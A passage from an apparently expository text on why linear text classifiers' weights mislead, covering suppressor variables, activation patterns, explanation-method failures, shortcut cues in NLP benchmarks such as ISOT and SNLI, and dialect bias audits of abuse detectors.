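On its own, the second feature is useless for predicting s. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so weights of 1 and −1 recover s perfectly. Someone reading those weights would conclude that the two features are equally informative.

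In text, x₁ might be the number of hostile words, which rises with both hostility and length, and x₂ might be a measure of length. A negative weight on length could mean that hostile messages tend to be short. It could also mean that the model subtracts the part of the hostile-word count that comes from length. Sadri's observation that word count heavily influenced the Davidson classifier fits either explanation.

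Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a more extreme case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a paper about classifiers trained on brain recordings. The first feature averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, and the second averages zero in both. Within each class, the features have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first. Including the second feature raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. If the noise is bell-shaped and the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 93 to 99 per cent.

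The sign of a weight can mislead too. If x₂ = d + 0.2s, the second feature rises with the signal, but subtracting it from x₁ still removes the disturbance, leaving x₁ − x₂ = 0.8s. A word that is more common in abusive messages can therefore have a weight that lowers the abuse score. L1 regularisation does not prevent this, because it keeps a suppressor that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

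Suppressors also complicate the search for bias. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute because subtracting it makes the score independent of that attribute. Suppose that x₁ = s + d is a count of swear words, where s is hostility and d is dialect, and that x₂ = d is a marker of the dialect. The score x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it measures only hostility. If an auditor notices the dialect marker and deletes it, the score becomes s + d, which depends on dialect.

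### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that uses the data as well as the weights. They call the weights an extraction filter, because they combine the measurements in a way that extracts a signal and cancels noise. The activation pattern describes the reverse relationship, which is how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each measurement. For a model with a single output, the pattern value of feature j is proportional to its covariance with the score:

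aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, score) = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) wₖ

The sum runs over all features, so each feature's value includes the weights of the features it varies with. In the two-class example, the variance of the first feature across both classes is 1.5² + 1.02 = 3.27. With weights of 1 and 2, the pattern is

a₁ = 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

a₂ = −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The useless feature now gets zero. If the features were uncorrelated, each pattern value would be the feature's weight times its variance, and features with equal variance would rank the same by weight as by pattern. Haufe and colleagues say that features in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Text features rarely are either, because n-grams overlap so much. Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces use the correction. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* recommends patterns because a filter's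 weights may reflect noise to be removed as well as task-related activity.

The pattern also partly reverses dilution. Suppose the 190 features with weights of 0.02 each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and the conspicuous word also has a variance of 1 but is uncorrelated with them. Each weak feature's pattern value is 0.02 × (1 + 189 × 0.1), or about 0.40. The word's pattern value is still 1.5, the same as its weight, so it is less than four times that of each weak feature, while its weight is 75 times as large.

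But a feature with a weight of zero can have a high pattern value because it accompanies features that the model does use, even though editing it would not change any score. The pattern also has no entry for a property that nobody measured. An inspector who has recorded each writer's dialect can add it as a column with zero weight and calculate its covariance with the score. Without that column, the inspector still has to guess what the n-grams in the corrected list have in common.

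It is less clear how often large weights mislead in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) tested this in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* with recordings from electrodes in a patient's brain. They added artificial signals of varying strength to between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable electrodes and trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect them. Electrodes without a signal seldom ranked among the top ten, and these errors disappeared when the signals were strong. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, although researchers often treat that method as the ground truth.

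Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's results count against the idea that large weights are usually meaningless. However, they did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which produce suppressors, and they note that it is hard to tell how strong the signal is in a real problem. They also found that averaging the absolute weights for each electrode improved the match with the true signal, raising the similarity from 0.66 to 0.84 for one classifier. Grouping would also help with diluted text features, but it requires knowing which features belong together, and for a latent attribute we don't know that.

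### Which explanation methods have the same fault

Developers often use a separate explanation method to score each feature's importance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically what a range of these methods do with a suppressor, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence.) They used two features, of which only the first differed between the classes. If the noise in the two has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the best classifier has weights in the ratio

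w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Its weight grows without limit as the suppressor becomes less noisy relative to the informative feature. The table shows what several methods return for this classifier when c is not zero.

| Method | What it calculates | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted near one input | Not zero |
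| SHAP | A feature's average effect on one output across combinations of features | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of a feature, as if the others were independent of it | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to an input that reverses the decision | Not zero |
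| Activation pattern | Covariance of a feature with the output | Zero |
| M-plot | Average output among real inputs with a given feature value | Zero |
| FIRM | How much the averages in an M-plot vary | Zero |

LIME assigns importance to the suppressor because it approximates the classifier with a linear model. The classifier here is already linear, so LIME returns the classifier's weights up to scale. The last three methods avoid this fault by comparing the output with the feature's values as they occur in the data. Accounting for correlations is not always enough, since a version of SHAP that does so still assigns some importance to the suppressor.

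Ablation, which researchers also use to check explanations, does not catch the error. Removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, so an explanation that ranks it highly passes the check. The drop shows that the model used the feature, but the model may have used it only to remove noise from another feature.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on larger models in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images with 64 pixels each. The signal was in the upper and lower left corners and a distractor was in the upper left and upper right, so anything a method highlighted on the right was an error. At the strongest signal, logistic regression classified the images almost perfectly, and the activation pattern and FIRM came close to a perfect AUC for separating the informative pixels from the rest. LIME and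 permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. Permutation importance assigned more importance to the corner that held only the distractor than to the corner that held only the signal.

### Units, preprocessing and hashing

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units. A weight of −0.01 per character has the same effect as −1 per hundred characters, but only the second is likely to appear in a list of the top twenty weights. Under L2 regularisation, the choice of units also changes the model, because the penalty on −1 is 10,000 times the penalty on −0.01.

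Dividing every feature by its standard deviation removes the units but can reverse the ranking of the weights. A word that occurs in one document in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a weight of 1.5 on its presence becomes 0.015. The 1.5 measures the word's effect on the score of a document that contains it, while the 0.015 measures how much the word varies scores across the collection. TF-IDF also scales the features, so the same weight can have different effects for different words. A weight of 0.3 adds about 2.1 to the score for a word with a TF-IDF value of 7.1, but only about 0.27 for a word with a value of 0.9.

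Preprocessing can also merge features before they get a weight. The Porter stemmer reduces "university", "universal" and "universe" to "univers", so one weight covers all three. A lexicon score combines hundreds or thousands of words into one number. Its weight shows how much the total matters, but not which words account for that.

fastText assigns n-grams to slots by hashing, which can remove the feature names altogether. If 50 million different word pairs share its 10 million slots, each slot holds five pairs on average. The file may show that slot 4,812,077 has a large weight but not which pairs use it. An inspector with the training text can find those pairs by running every pair through the same hash function. The weight still reflects all of them, usually the common pairs more than the rare ones.

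### The dispute over transparent models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can read instead of opaque ones explained afterwards. Her examples include scoring systems like those in medicine, which add up a few points for the answers to a few questions. The program RiskSLIM finds such systems automatically, and another, CORELS, produces short lists of rules. The models from both programs look simple but achieve competitive accuracy.

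The case for these models is strong when the number of features is small. A scoring system with five yes/no questions has only 32 possible sets of answers, so an inspector can list every score it can give and check which groups of people receive each one. With so few features, an attribute cannot be spread across many minor ones.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argues that a linear model is not necessarily interpretable. He distinguishes several kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and calculate its output, and decomposable if each feature and weight has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Linear models keep this last advantage over neural networks, but they stop being simulatable when they have very many features and stop being decomposable when the features are heavily engineered.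 Neural networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least have an intuitive meaning. Lipton concedes that linear models have the better record in studies of the natural world.

The Davidson classifier has thousands of n-grams, so Lipton's objection applies to it, and it is unlike Rudin's best examples. A reader could still account exactly for one tweet's score by adding up the contributions of its n-grams, tags and counts by hand, since a 20-word tweet contains at most 57 runs of one to three words. But this doesn't reveal that tweets in one dialect score higher than tweets in others, because seeing that requires comparing many tweets.

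The suppressor literature makes a stronger argument than Lipton, because its examples need only two features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues make the point against Rudin by name. In their example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but its marker has a different normal level in each. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex has a large weight may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

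A readable model can be misread, but reading its weights can still be useful. With two features, or five, a person can check how they are related in the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* says that sparse models reduce the number of features to investigate, but that a remaining feature may still be a suppressor. For a classifier with thousands of correlated features, that investigation is as large as the original problem, and publishing the weights does little to shorten it.

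### Formal standards and newer corrections

Part of the disagreement is about what "important" means. *Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes a minimum standard called the statistical association property. An explanation method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the label. In the simple linear examples, the activation pattern meets this standard and the weights do not.

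The standard does not suit every purpose. In the model x₁ − x₂, changing only the recorded value of x₂ changes the score, so someone who wants to know which edits would alter a decision needs to know about x₂. But if the disturbance d changes in the world, both features move together and the score stays the same. The 2026 paper acknowledges that people need different information. A regulator may ask whether race unduly affects decisions, whereas a developer may want to know which features the model can do without. The paper argues that researchers should define each question formally before designing a method to answer it.

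The statistical association property is too weak to guarantee that a method reveals a latent attribute. If one publisher's articles make up most of the positive examples, that publisher's spellings are associated with the label. A method with the property can correctly mark each spelling as important, but the inspector still has to work out that the spellings belong to a house style.

Activation patterns were developed for linear models, so they do not directly apply to boosted trees. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends them with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. It then takes training examples near that input and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. It uses this output instead of the true label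 because using the label would explain the task rather than the classifier.

In one example, the three features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The third feature is a suppressor, since the best classifier uses the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ only removes d from the other two features. LIME gives x₃ substantial importance, and PatternLocal gives it almost none.

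On artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods in the harder tests. But when shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known answers, which someone inspecting a real classifier does not have.

The PatternLocal experiments did not include text. The method needs training examples close to the input, and it assumes that a feature means roughly the same thing in each. Word counts fit that assumption better than pixels in ordinary photographs, because the column for "whilst" always counts "whilst". The need for close examples is harder to meet, since two short messages on the same subject may share hardly any n-grams.

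## Experiments that remove features: what benchmark classifiers had learned

Researchers can run an ablation or a related experiment when the weights don't show what a classifier relies on. A partial-input baseline withholds information that the task seems to require, such as the story when the task is to choose its ending. If the score stays well above chance, the benchmark contains a cue that its designers did not intend. A deletion probe is an ablation that removes the features with the largest weights. If performance collapses after a few deletions, those features carried the cue. If it falls slowly, many other features carry similar information. A disjoint split keeps every feature but tests the classifier on sources, authors or topics absent from the training data, which shows whether the cue still works on them.

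Retraining the model after deleting features prevents a suppressor variable from subtracting a disturbance that is no longer there. It also lets the model give more weight to substitutes for the deleted features. The result therefore measures how much information the remaining features contain about the label, not how much the original model relied on the deleted ones.

### A fake-news benchmark that needs no articles

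*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) applied all of these methods to the ISOT corpus, a popular collection of real and fake news on which researchers routinely report F1 scores above 0.98. The 21,417 genuine articles all came from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. No publisher appears in both classes, so a classifier can score almost perfectly by recognising the publisher, without any evidence about whether a story is true. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and concentrates on this one corpus, though Verma has released the code.

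Verma trained four linear models on the TF-IDF scores of up to 50,000 single words and word pairs. The best was a passive-aggressive classifier, which adjusts its weights whenever it gets a training example wrong or only narrowly right. On a random test set, it reached an F1 of 0.9905 and misclassified 68 of 7,766 articles.

Each article in the corpus also has a subject field. Genuine articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other values, such as "left-news". A classifier that received only this field classified every test article correctly, for an F1 of 1.000.

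Verma left that field out, as a careful researcher would, and then removed two other obvious giveaways, the Reuters tag and duplicate articles. The tag, usually part of an opening such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)", occurs in 99.2 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. The corpus contains thousands of duplicates, so after an ordinary random split, 19.4 per cent of the test articles occur word for word in the training data. The table gives the scores of a logistic regression.

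| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, uncorrected | 0.9935 |
| Title and text without the Reuters tag | 0.9886 |
| Title and text without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and text without either | 0.9814 |

The two corrections together cost only 1.2 points. Whatever else distinguishes the classes is still enough for a nearly perfect score.

### Deleting a thousand words

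Verma next ranked the single words by absolute weight and deleted the top ones from the vocabulary, along with every word pair containing them.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

By the last row, the shortfall from a perfect score has roughly quadrupled, but performance never collapses the way it would if the classifier relied on a handful of words.

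We should expect a slow decline like this when a classifier adds up many weak features. In the earlier example, 1,600 independent weak features identified the group 98 per cent of the time. If we delete a quarter of them, the gap between the groups shrinks only from 4 standard deviations to about 3.5, and the sum still identifies the group 96 per cent of the time. The average article in Verma's training set contains about 190 of the 50,000 features, so even if few of the remaining features differ between the groups, an article has many chances to contain some of them. Training also divides weight among similar features, so the top thousand may not include most of the useful ones.

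Two further results fit this explanation. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms gave a score of 0.9835, slightly better than the full 50,000, so the larger vocabulary must be highly redundant. Headlines alone gave a score of 0.9265. Verma also found that 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.9334. This is weaker evidence that the signal is spread out, because a classifier could also learn a single giveaway word from a small sample.

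Verma attributes the remaining signal to house style. The first twenty words deleted included "said" and several weekday names, which are typical of news-agency reports, and "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from web publishers' captions and picture credits. However, the twenty also included "gop", "obama", "hillary" and "republican". These words reflect an article's subject, and the deletion probe cannot separate a publisher's style from its choice of subjects.

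### New topics, later dates and another corpus

To separate the two, Verma trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The training set contained genuine articles from "politicsNews" and fake ones from "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set contained genuine articles from "worldnews" and fake ones from the remaining three subjects. A classifier that relied only on the vocabulary of American politics should fail this test.

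The best linear model got worse but still worked. Its average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fake articles above genuine ones (1 is perfect), fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Its F1 at the classifier's normal threshold fell much further, from 0.9905 to 0.8067.

Part of the fall in F1 comes from the make-up of the test set, in which only 11.9 per cent of articles are fake, compared with 46.1 per cent in the random one. If π is the share of fake articles, R is recall and f is the share of genuine articles that the classifier wrongly flags, then

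precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

On the new topics, recall (R) was 0.95 and the false positive rate (f) was about 0.055. These rates give a precision of 0.70 when the proportion of positives (π) is 0.119, and a precision of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.943 when π is 0.461. Verma obtained the same F1 by discarding genuine articles at random until the proportions matched those of the first test.

Verma concludes that class proportions and a badly placed threshold explain most of the collapse. This understates how much the classifier's errors changed. Its false alarm rate rose almost tenfold from the 0.6 per cent of genuine articles it flagged on the random test set. If the error rates had stayed the same, the new proportions would have lowered F1 only to about 0.97. The drop to 0.81 required both the new proportions and the higher false alarm rate, because false alarms lower F1 most when genuine articles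 are in the majority.

Verma also treats average precision as unaffected by class proportions, which is not quite right, because a random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second. In another test, which can serve as a control, Verma trained the classifier on earlier articles and tested it on the latest ones, only 11.3 per cent of which were fake. Average precision was still 0.9964, so a small share of fake articles cannot account for most of the fall to 0.9475 on new topics.

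The split by date revealed almost nothing. F1 was 0.9914 after Verma matched the proportions, about the same as on the random test set. The articles date mainly from 2016 and 2017, and the publishers' habits evidently changed little in that time. Testing on later data can't reveal a cue that stays constant over time, although researchers often recommend it because later data resembles real use.

The split by topic is hard to interpret for a different reason. The subject field also reflects an article's section or outlet and its collection date, so the split changed more than the topic. The genuine articles still came from Reuters, so the classifier could keep using much of the Reuters house style. A test with entirely new publishers might have been harder.

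In a more drastic test, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and applied them to LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression and 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier, where 0.5 is chance. The passive-aggressive classifier was correct for 52 per cent of the 1,267 statements, whereas calling every statement true would have been correct for 56 per cent.

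This result is good evidence that a high ISOT score does not indicate a general ability to recognise falsehood. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the LIAR texts differed in length as well as source. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415, so the classifier had far fewer features to add up. Verma acknowledges this problem and proposes repeating the test on full articles from another corpus.

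### A larger model on the same articles

Word counts might be too crude to capture evidence of truth that a more capable model would find. Verma tested this on the same articles and splits with DistilBERT, a neural language model with about 66 million parameters that takes word order and context into account.

| Test set | Average precision, linear | Average precision, DistilBERT | Matched F1, linear | Matched F1, DistilBERT |
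|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| New topics | 0.9475 | 0.8711 | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| Later dates | 0.9964 | 0.9999 | 0.9914 | 0.9985 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random test set but much worse on new topics. At its normal threshold, it flagged about 77 per cent of the genuine articles on new topics as fake, and its F1 was 0.26. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and average precision was below the linear model's every time.

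A user following the usual development process would have had no warning. Developers choose between versions of a model by testing them on a validation set. Verma took this set from the training topics because a real developer would have no labelled articles on the new topics. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it.

Verma attributes DistilBERT's poor result to the larger model using its capacity to recognise publishers more precisely. Nothing in the training data favoured a rule based on the truth over one based on the publisher, because both would fit every article. Punctuation may also have contributed. DistilBERT received text with punctuation and digits, which were removed for the linear models. Because punctuation is part of a house style, it may have supplied more of the misleading cue, although Verma argues that the extra input was an advantage and so cannot explain the poor result. The comparison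 also covers only one neural model with one set of training settings, so it doesn't establish that larger models generally do worse under such a shift.

### Choosing an ending without the story

Researchers had found similar cues in other benchmarks almost a decade earlier, including the story cloze task, a test of common sense in which a program gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The same paid writer wrote both the right and the wrong ending for a given story, so differences in style between authors could not reveal the answer. The designers tried nine simple methods, which performed at about chance.

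In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a logistic regression on the endings alone. Its features were the number of words, runs of four characters, and runs of one to five words. In the word runs, part-of-speech tags replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which removed most of the subject matter from those features. The classifier labelled single endings as right or wrong with 64.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

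In the actual task, the classifier could compare two endings, and its accuracy rose to 72.4 per cent. Much of that increase is expected from the comparison alone. If the scores are normally distributed, an accuracy of 64.5 per cent on single endings implies that the mean scores of right and wrong endings differ by 0.74 standard deviations. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so the classifier should choose correctly with probability Φ(0.74/√2), or about 70 per cent. The best published system at the time, which also used the stories, was only 2.3 points more accurate than the classifier.

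The score reflected the instruction that the writer had received. Wrong endings used slightly different language from right ones, even when the same person wrote both. Each difference was small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47, and among reasonably common features the largest weight was 0.21, for an ending that began with a proper noun.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested the groups of features separately. Character runs alone gave 63.9 per cent accuracy and word runs alone gave 61.2, compared with 64.5 for the full model. Deleting only the word runs would reduce accuracy little, so an experimenter might conclude that they did not matter, even though they do nearly as well alone as the full model. Deleting one group at a time underestimates any signal that several groups share.

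Different instructions to writers might prevent the problem. Writers for COPA, another common-sense benchmark, had to be brief and avoid proper names and slang. The same method achieved 53.2 per cent accuracy on COPA, close to chance. COPA is also much smaller, with 1,000 examples, so the instructions may not be the only reason for the low accuracy.

### Half of a textual inference

Textual inference benchmarks such as SNLI and its successor MultiNLI offer a particularly clear partial-input test, because each label describes the relationship between two sentences. Paid workers received one sentence, the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that follows from it (entailment), one that contradicts it (contradiction) and one that does neither (neutral). A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should be unable to tell which label is correct.

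Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the same baseline. A logistic regression on word and character n-grams gave similar results.

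The cues came from the workers' habits. They often contradicted a premise by adding a negation or writing that somebody was sleeping. They wrote entailments by replacing specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the example in their instructions. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, with a median of 9 words, while 60 per cent of entailments had 7 or fewer. No single word accounts for much of the result, since none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI occurred in more than 3.2 per cent of contradictions.

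*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets, and *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that the hypothesis-only model did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers, including a naive Bayes classifier that used only single words, also did well on hypotheses written by language models instead of people. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns.

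A partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists in the data, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. On SNLI, one of the best inference systems at the time scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 per cent on the second. The gap is consistent with the system relying on the cues, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

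*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested more directly whether classifiers use such cues. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. The program uses a language model to propose such patterns and keeps those reliably associated with a label. It then edits sentences to remove a pattern without changing the relationship between premise and hypothesis, and checks whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Of ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, another neural model trained on the same data, used six. On sentiment data, the procedure found no pattern that the classifier used, although some were associated with the label.

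Reliance on a cue therefore depends on the trained model as well as the data. The editing method works only for patterns that a short program can detect and an edit can remove, such as the word "never", and not for a house style spread over thousands of words.

### Topics and authors in abuse data

Some unintended cues are concentrated in so few words that deleting those words makes a visible difference. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examines a widely used dataset of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected by searching for terms likely to accompany abuse. Many of the tweets are about whether women should be football commentators, and these are often sexist. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

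A fastText classifier reached an F1 of 0.805 on this dataset. That was suspiciously high, because fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an explicitly abusive word, and F1 was only 0.70 and 0.72 on two other datasets with a lot of implicit abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that they judged irrelevant to abuse, F1 fell to 0.747. When they instead removed the 17 search terms, it fell to 0.763. Removing the 25 topic words therefore lowered the score by 5.8 points, slightly more than removing the thousand strongest words did in ISOT. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scores differ, but it illustrates how much faster performance falls when a cue is concentrated in a few words.

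Wiegand and colleagues gave the classifier 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70 per cent as abusive, but manual inspection showed that at most 5 per cent were.

A second, less visible problem with the dataset is that two accounts wrote more than 70 per cent of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99 per cent of the racist ones. A classifier can therefore detect "racism" by recognising one person's favourite subjects and turns of phrase. Removing the football words does not fix this. An author-disjoint split would expose the problem, but because one author wrote nearly all the racist tweets, either the training set or the test set would contain almost none of them. Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of tweets per author when building a dataset.

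They instead tested classifiers across datasets. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on five other datasets. Classifiers trained on either of two more randomly sampled datasets scored much higher on the other, at about 0.85. Tests of this kind change the topics, the authors and often the website at once, so they cannot show how much of the loss each change caused.

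### Which of two predictive attributes training selects

In ISOT, the publisher and the truth of an article always agree, so the data cannot determine which one a classifier should follow. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of choice with artificial data in which each example had two hidden properties. The study controlled how reliably each property predicted the label (its predictivity) and how easily a model could extract it from the input (its availability). It made a property more available by amplifying its contribution to the input, which has the same effect as repeating the property in many places or giving it a larger range of values.

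Some reliance on the easier, or more available, property is justified when it carries real information. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the trained model's reliance on that property minus the best possible classifier's. When both properties predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, neural networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that property was less predictive. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it.

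An L2 penalty can create a similar preference in linear classifiers over hand-built features, because the penalty is lower when many similar features share the weight. Suppose that 100 identical features indicate the publisher and one feature indicates whether the article is true. If the two sources of evidence always agree in training, the penalty is lowest when 99 per cent of the total weight goes to the publisher features. If a publisher whose training articles were all true later publishes a false one, the model will classify it as genuine. Real features are not identical, but a house style that affects hundreds of words has the same kind of advantage over evidence that appears in only a few.

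Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate outside such an experiment. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studied linear and other neural networks and found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label. When a set of bird photographs contained two shortcuts, the measure could miss the one the network learned later.

### What deletion cannot show

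Deletion experiments rarely identify the latent attribute by themselves. Verma could interpret the slow decline on ISOT because it was known that one class came from Reuters and the other from flagged websites. Schwartz and colleagues knew what instructions the writers had received. Without such knowledge, they could have concluded only that many features carry information about the label, which is also true in a classifier that works properly. A deletion curve would not have revealed that abuse classifiers respond to dialect, for example. Researchers found this by comparing tweets by dialect.

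A drop in performance is ambiguous too. "Animal" helps a hypothesis-only classifier recognise entailments, but it is also a correct generalisation of "dog", and a model that understands the sentences should use it. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting examples with obvious cues can remove this legitimate evidence. Deleting examples can also create new cues. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a classifier can learn to associate it with those labels.

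Deleting words from ISOT cannot show how a classifier would treat false articles from Reuters or true ones from the flagged outlets, because the dataset contains neither. For the same reason, it cannot teach the classifier to separate truth from publisher. Verma suggests building a corpus with both accurate and inaccurate articles from each publisher, for instance by using articles that the publisher later corrected or retracted.

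## Audits by group of author: abuse detectors and dialect

A group audit can reveal a latent attribute that neither the weights nor a deletion experiment would show. The auditor runs a trained classifier on outside texts whose authors are known or estimated to belong to different groups, and compares how often each group's texts get a given label. If the label fits each group's texts equally often, the rates should match. The auditor doesn't need the weights, but has to choose the groups in advance and find a way to tell them apart.

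Twitter does not record its users' race or dialect, so Davidson and colleagues used estimates from a language model in their 2019 audit of abuse detectors. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor presented the model in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016).

### How the tweets got a dialect label

Blodgett and colleagues started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. They matched each location to a census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up what proportion of its residents were white, black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these proportions over each user's tweets to get a rough description of the racial and ethnic makeup of the places the user tweeted from.

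The model has four categories, each with its own list of word frequencies, and assigns every word in every tweet to one of them. Apart from a small correction for rare words, the probability that a word belongs to category k is proportional to

(frequency of the word in category k) × (nₖ + 10πₖ) / (n + 10)

where n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of those are currently in category k, and πₖ is that group's share of the population where the user tweets. The neighbourhood thus counts as much as ten words. Suppose a user tweets from places where 80 per cent of residents are black, but only one of the nine other words in a tweet is in the black category. The second factor is then (1 + 8) / (9 + 10), or 0.47, instead of 0.8. The program went through the whole collection 300 times, updating the word frequencies as it reassigned words.

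The result agreed well with what linguists know about African-American English. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to its pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as frequent in the black category as elsewhere. Sentences like "I be tripping", in which "be" marks a habit, were about 12 times as common among users whose language was mostly in the black category as among those whose language was mostly in the white category.

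### Five datasets, one direction

Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of five Twitter datasets, using the TF-IDF scores of at most 10,000 runs of one to three words. For the comparison, they selected users whose tweets were on average at least 80 per cent in the black category and at most 10 per cent in the Hispanic and Asian categories combined, and applied the same rule to the white category. This gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each set and averaged the share that received each label.

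| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
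| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The annotators included crowdworkers, researchers and, for the Waseem data, feminist and anti-racism activists. In nine of the eleven rows, the classifier gave the label to black-aligned tweets more often. The largest ratios come from the 2017 Davidson data.

The racism label from the Waseem and Hovy data is the only one that the classifier gave more often to white-aligned tweets. Most of the racist examples in that dataset are anti-Muslim, and the n-word, in either spelling, occurs in only a handful of tweets. The classifier had little chance to learn about racism against black people and rarely applied the label to either group's tweets, so this exception is weak evidence of fair treatment.

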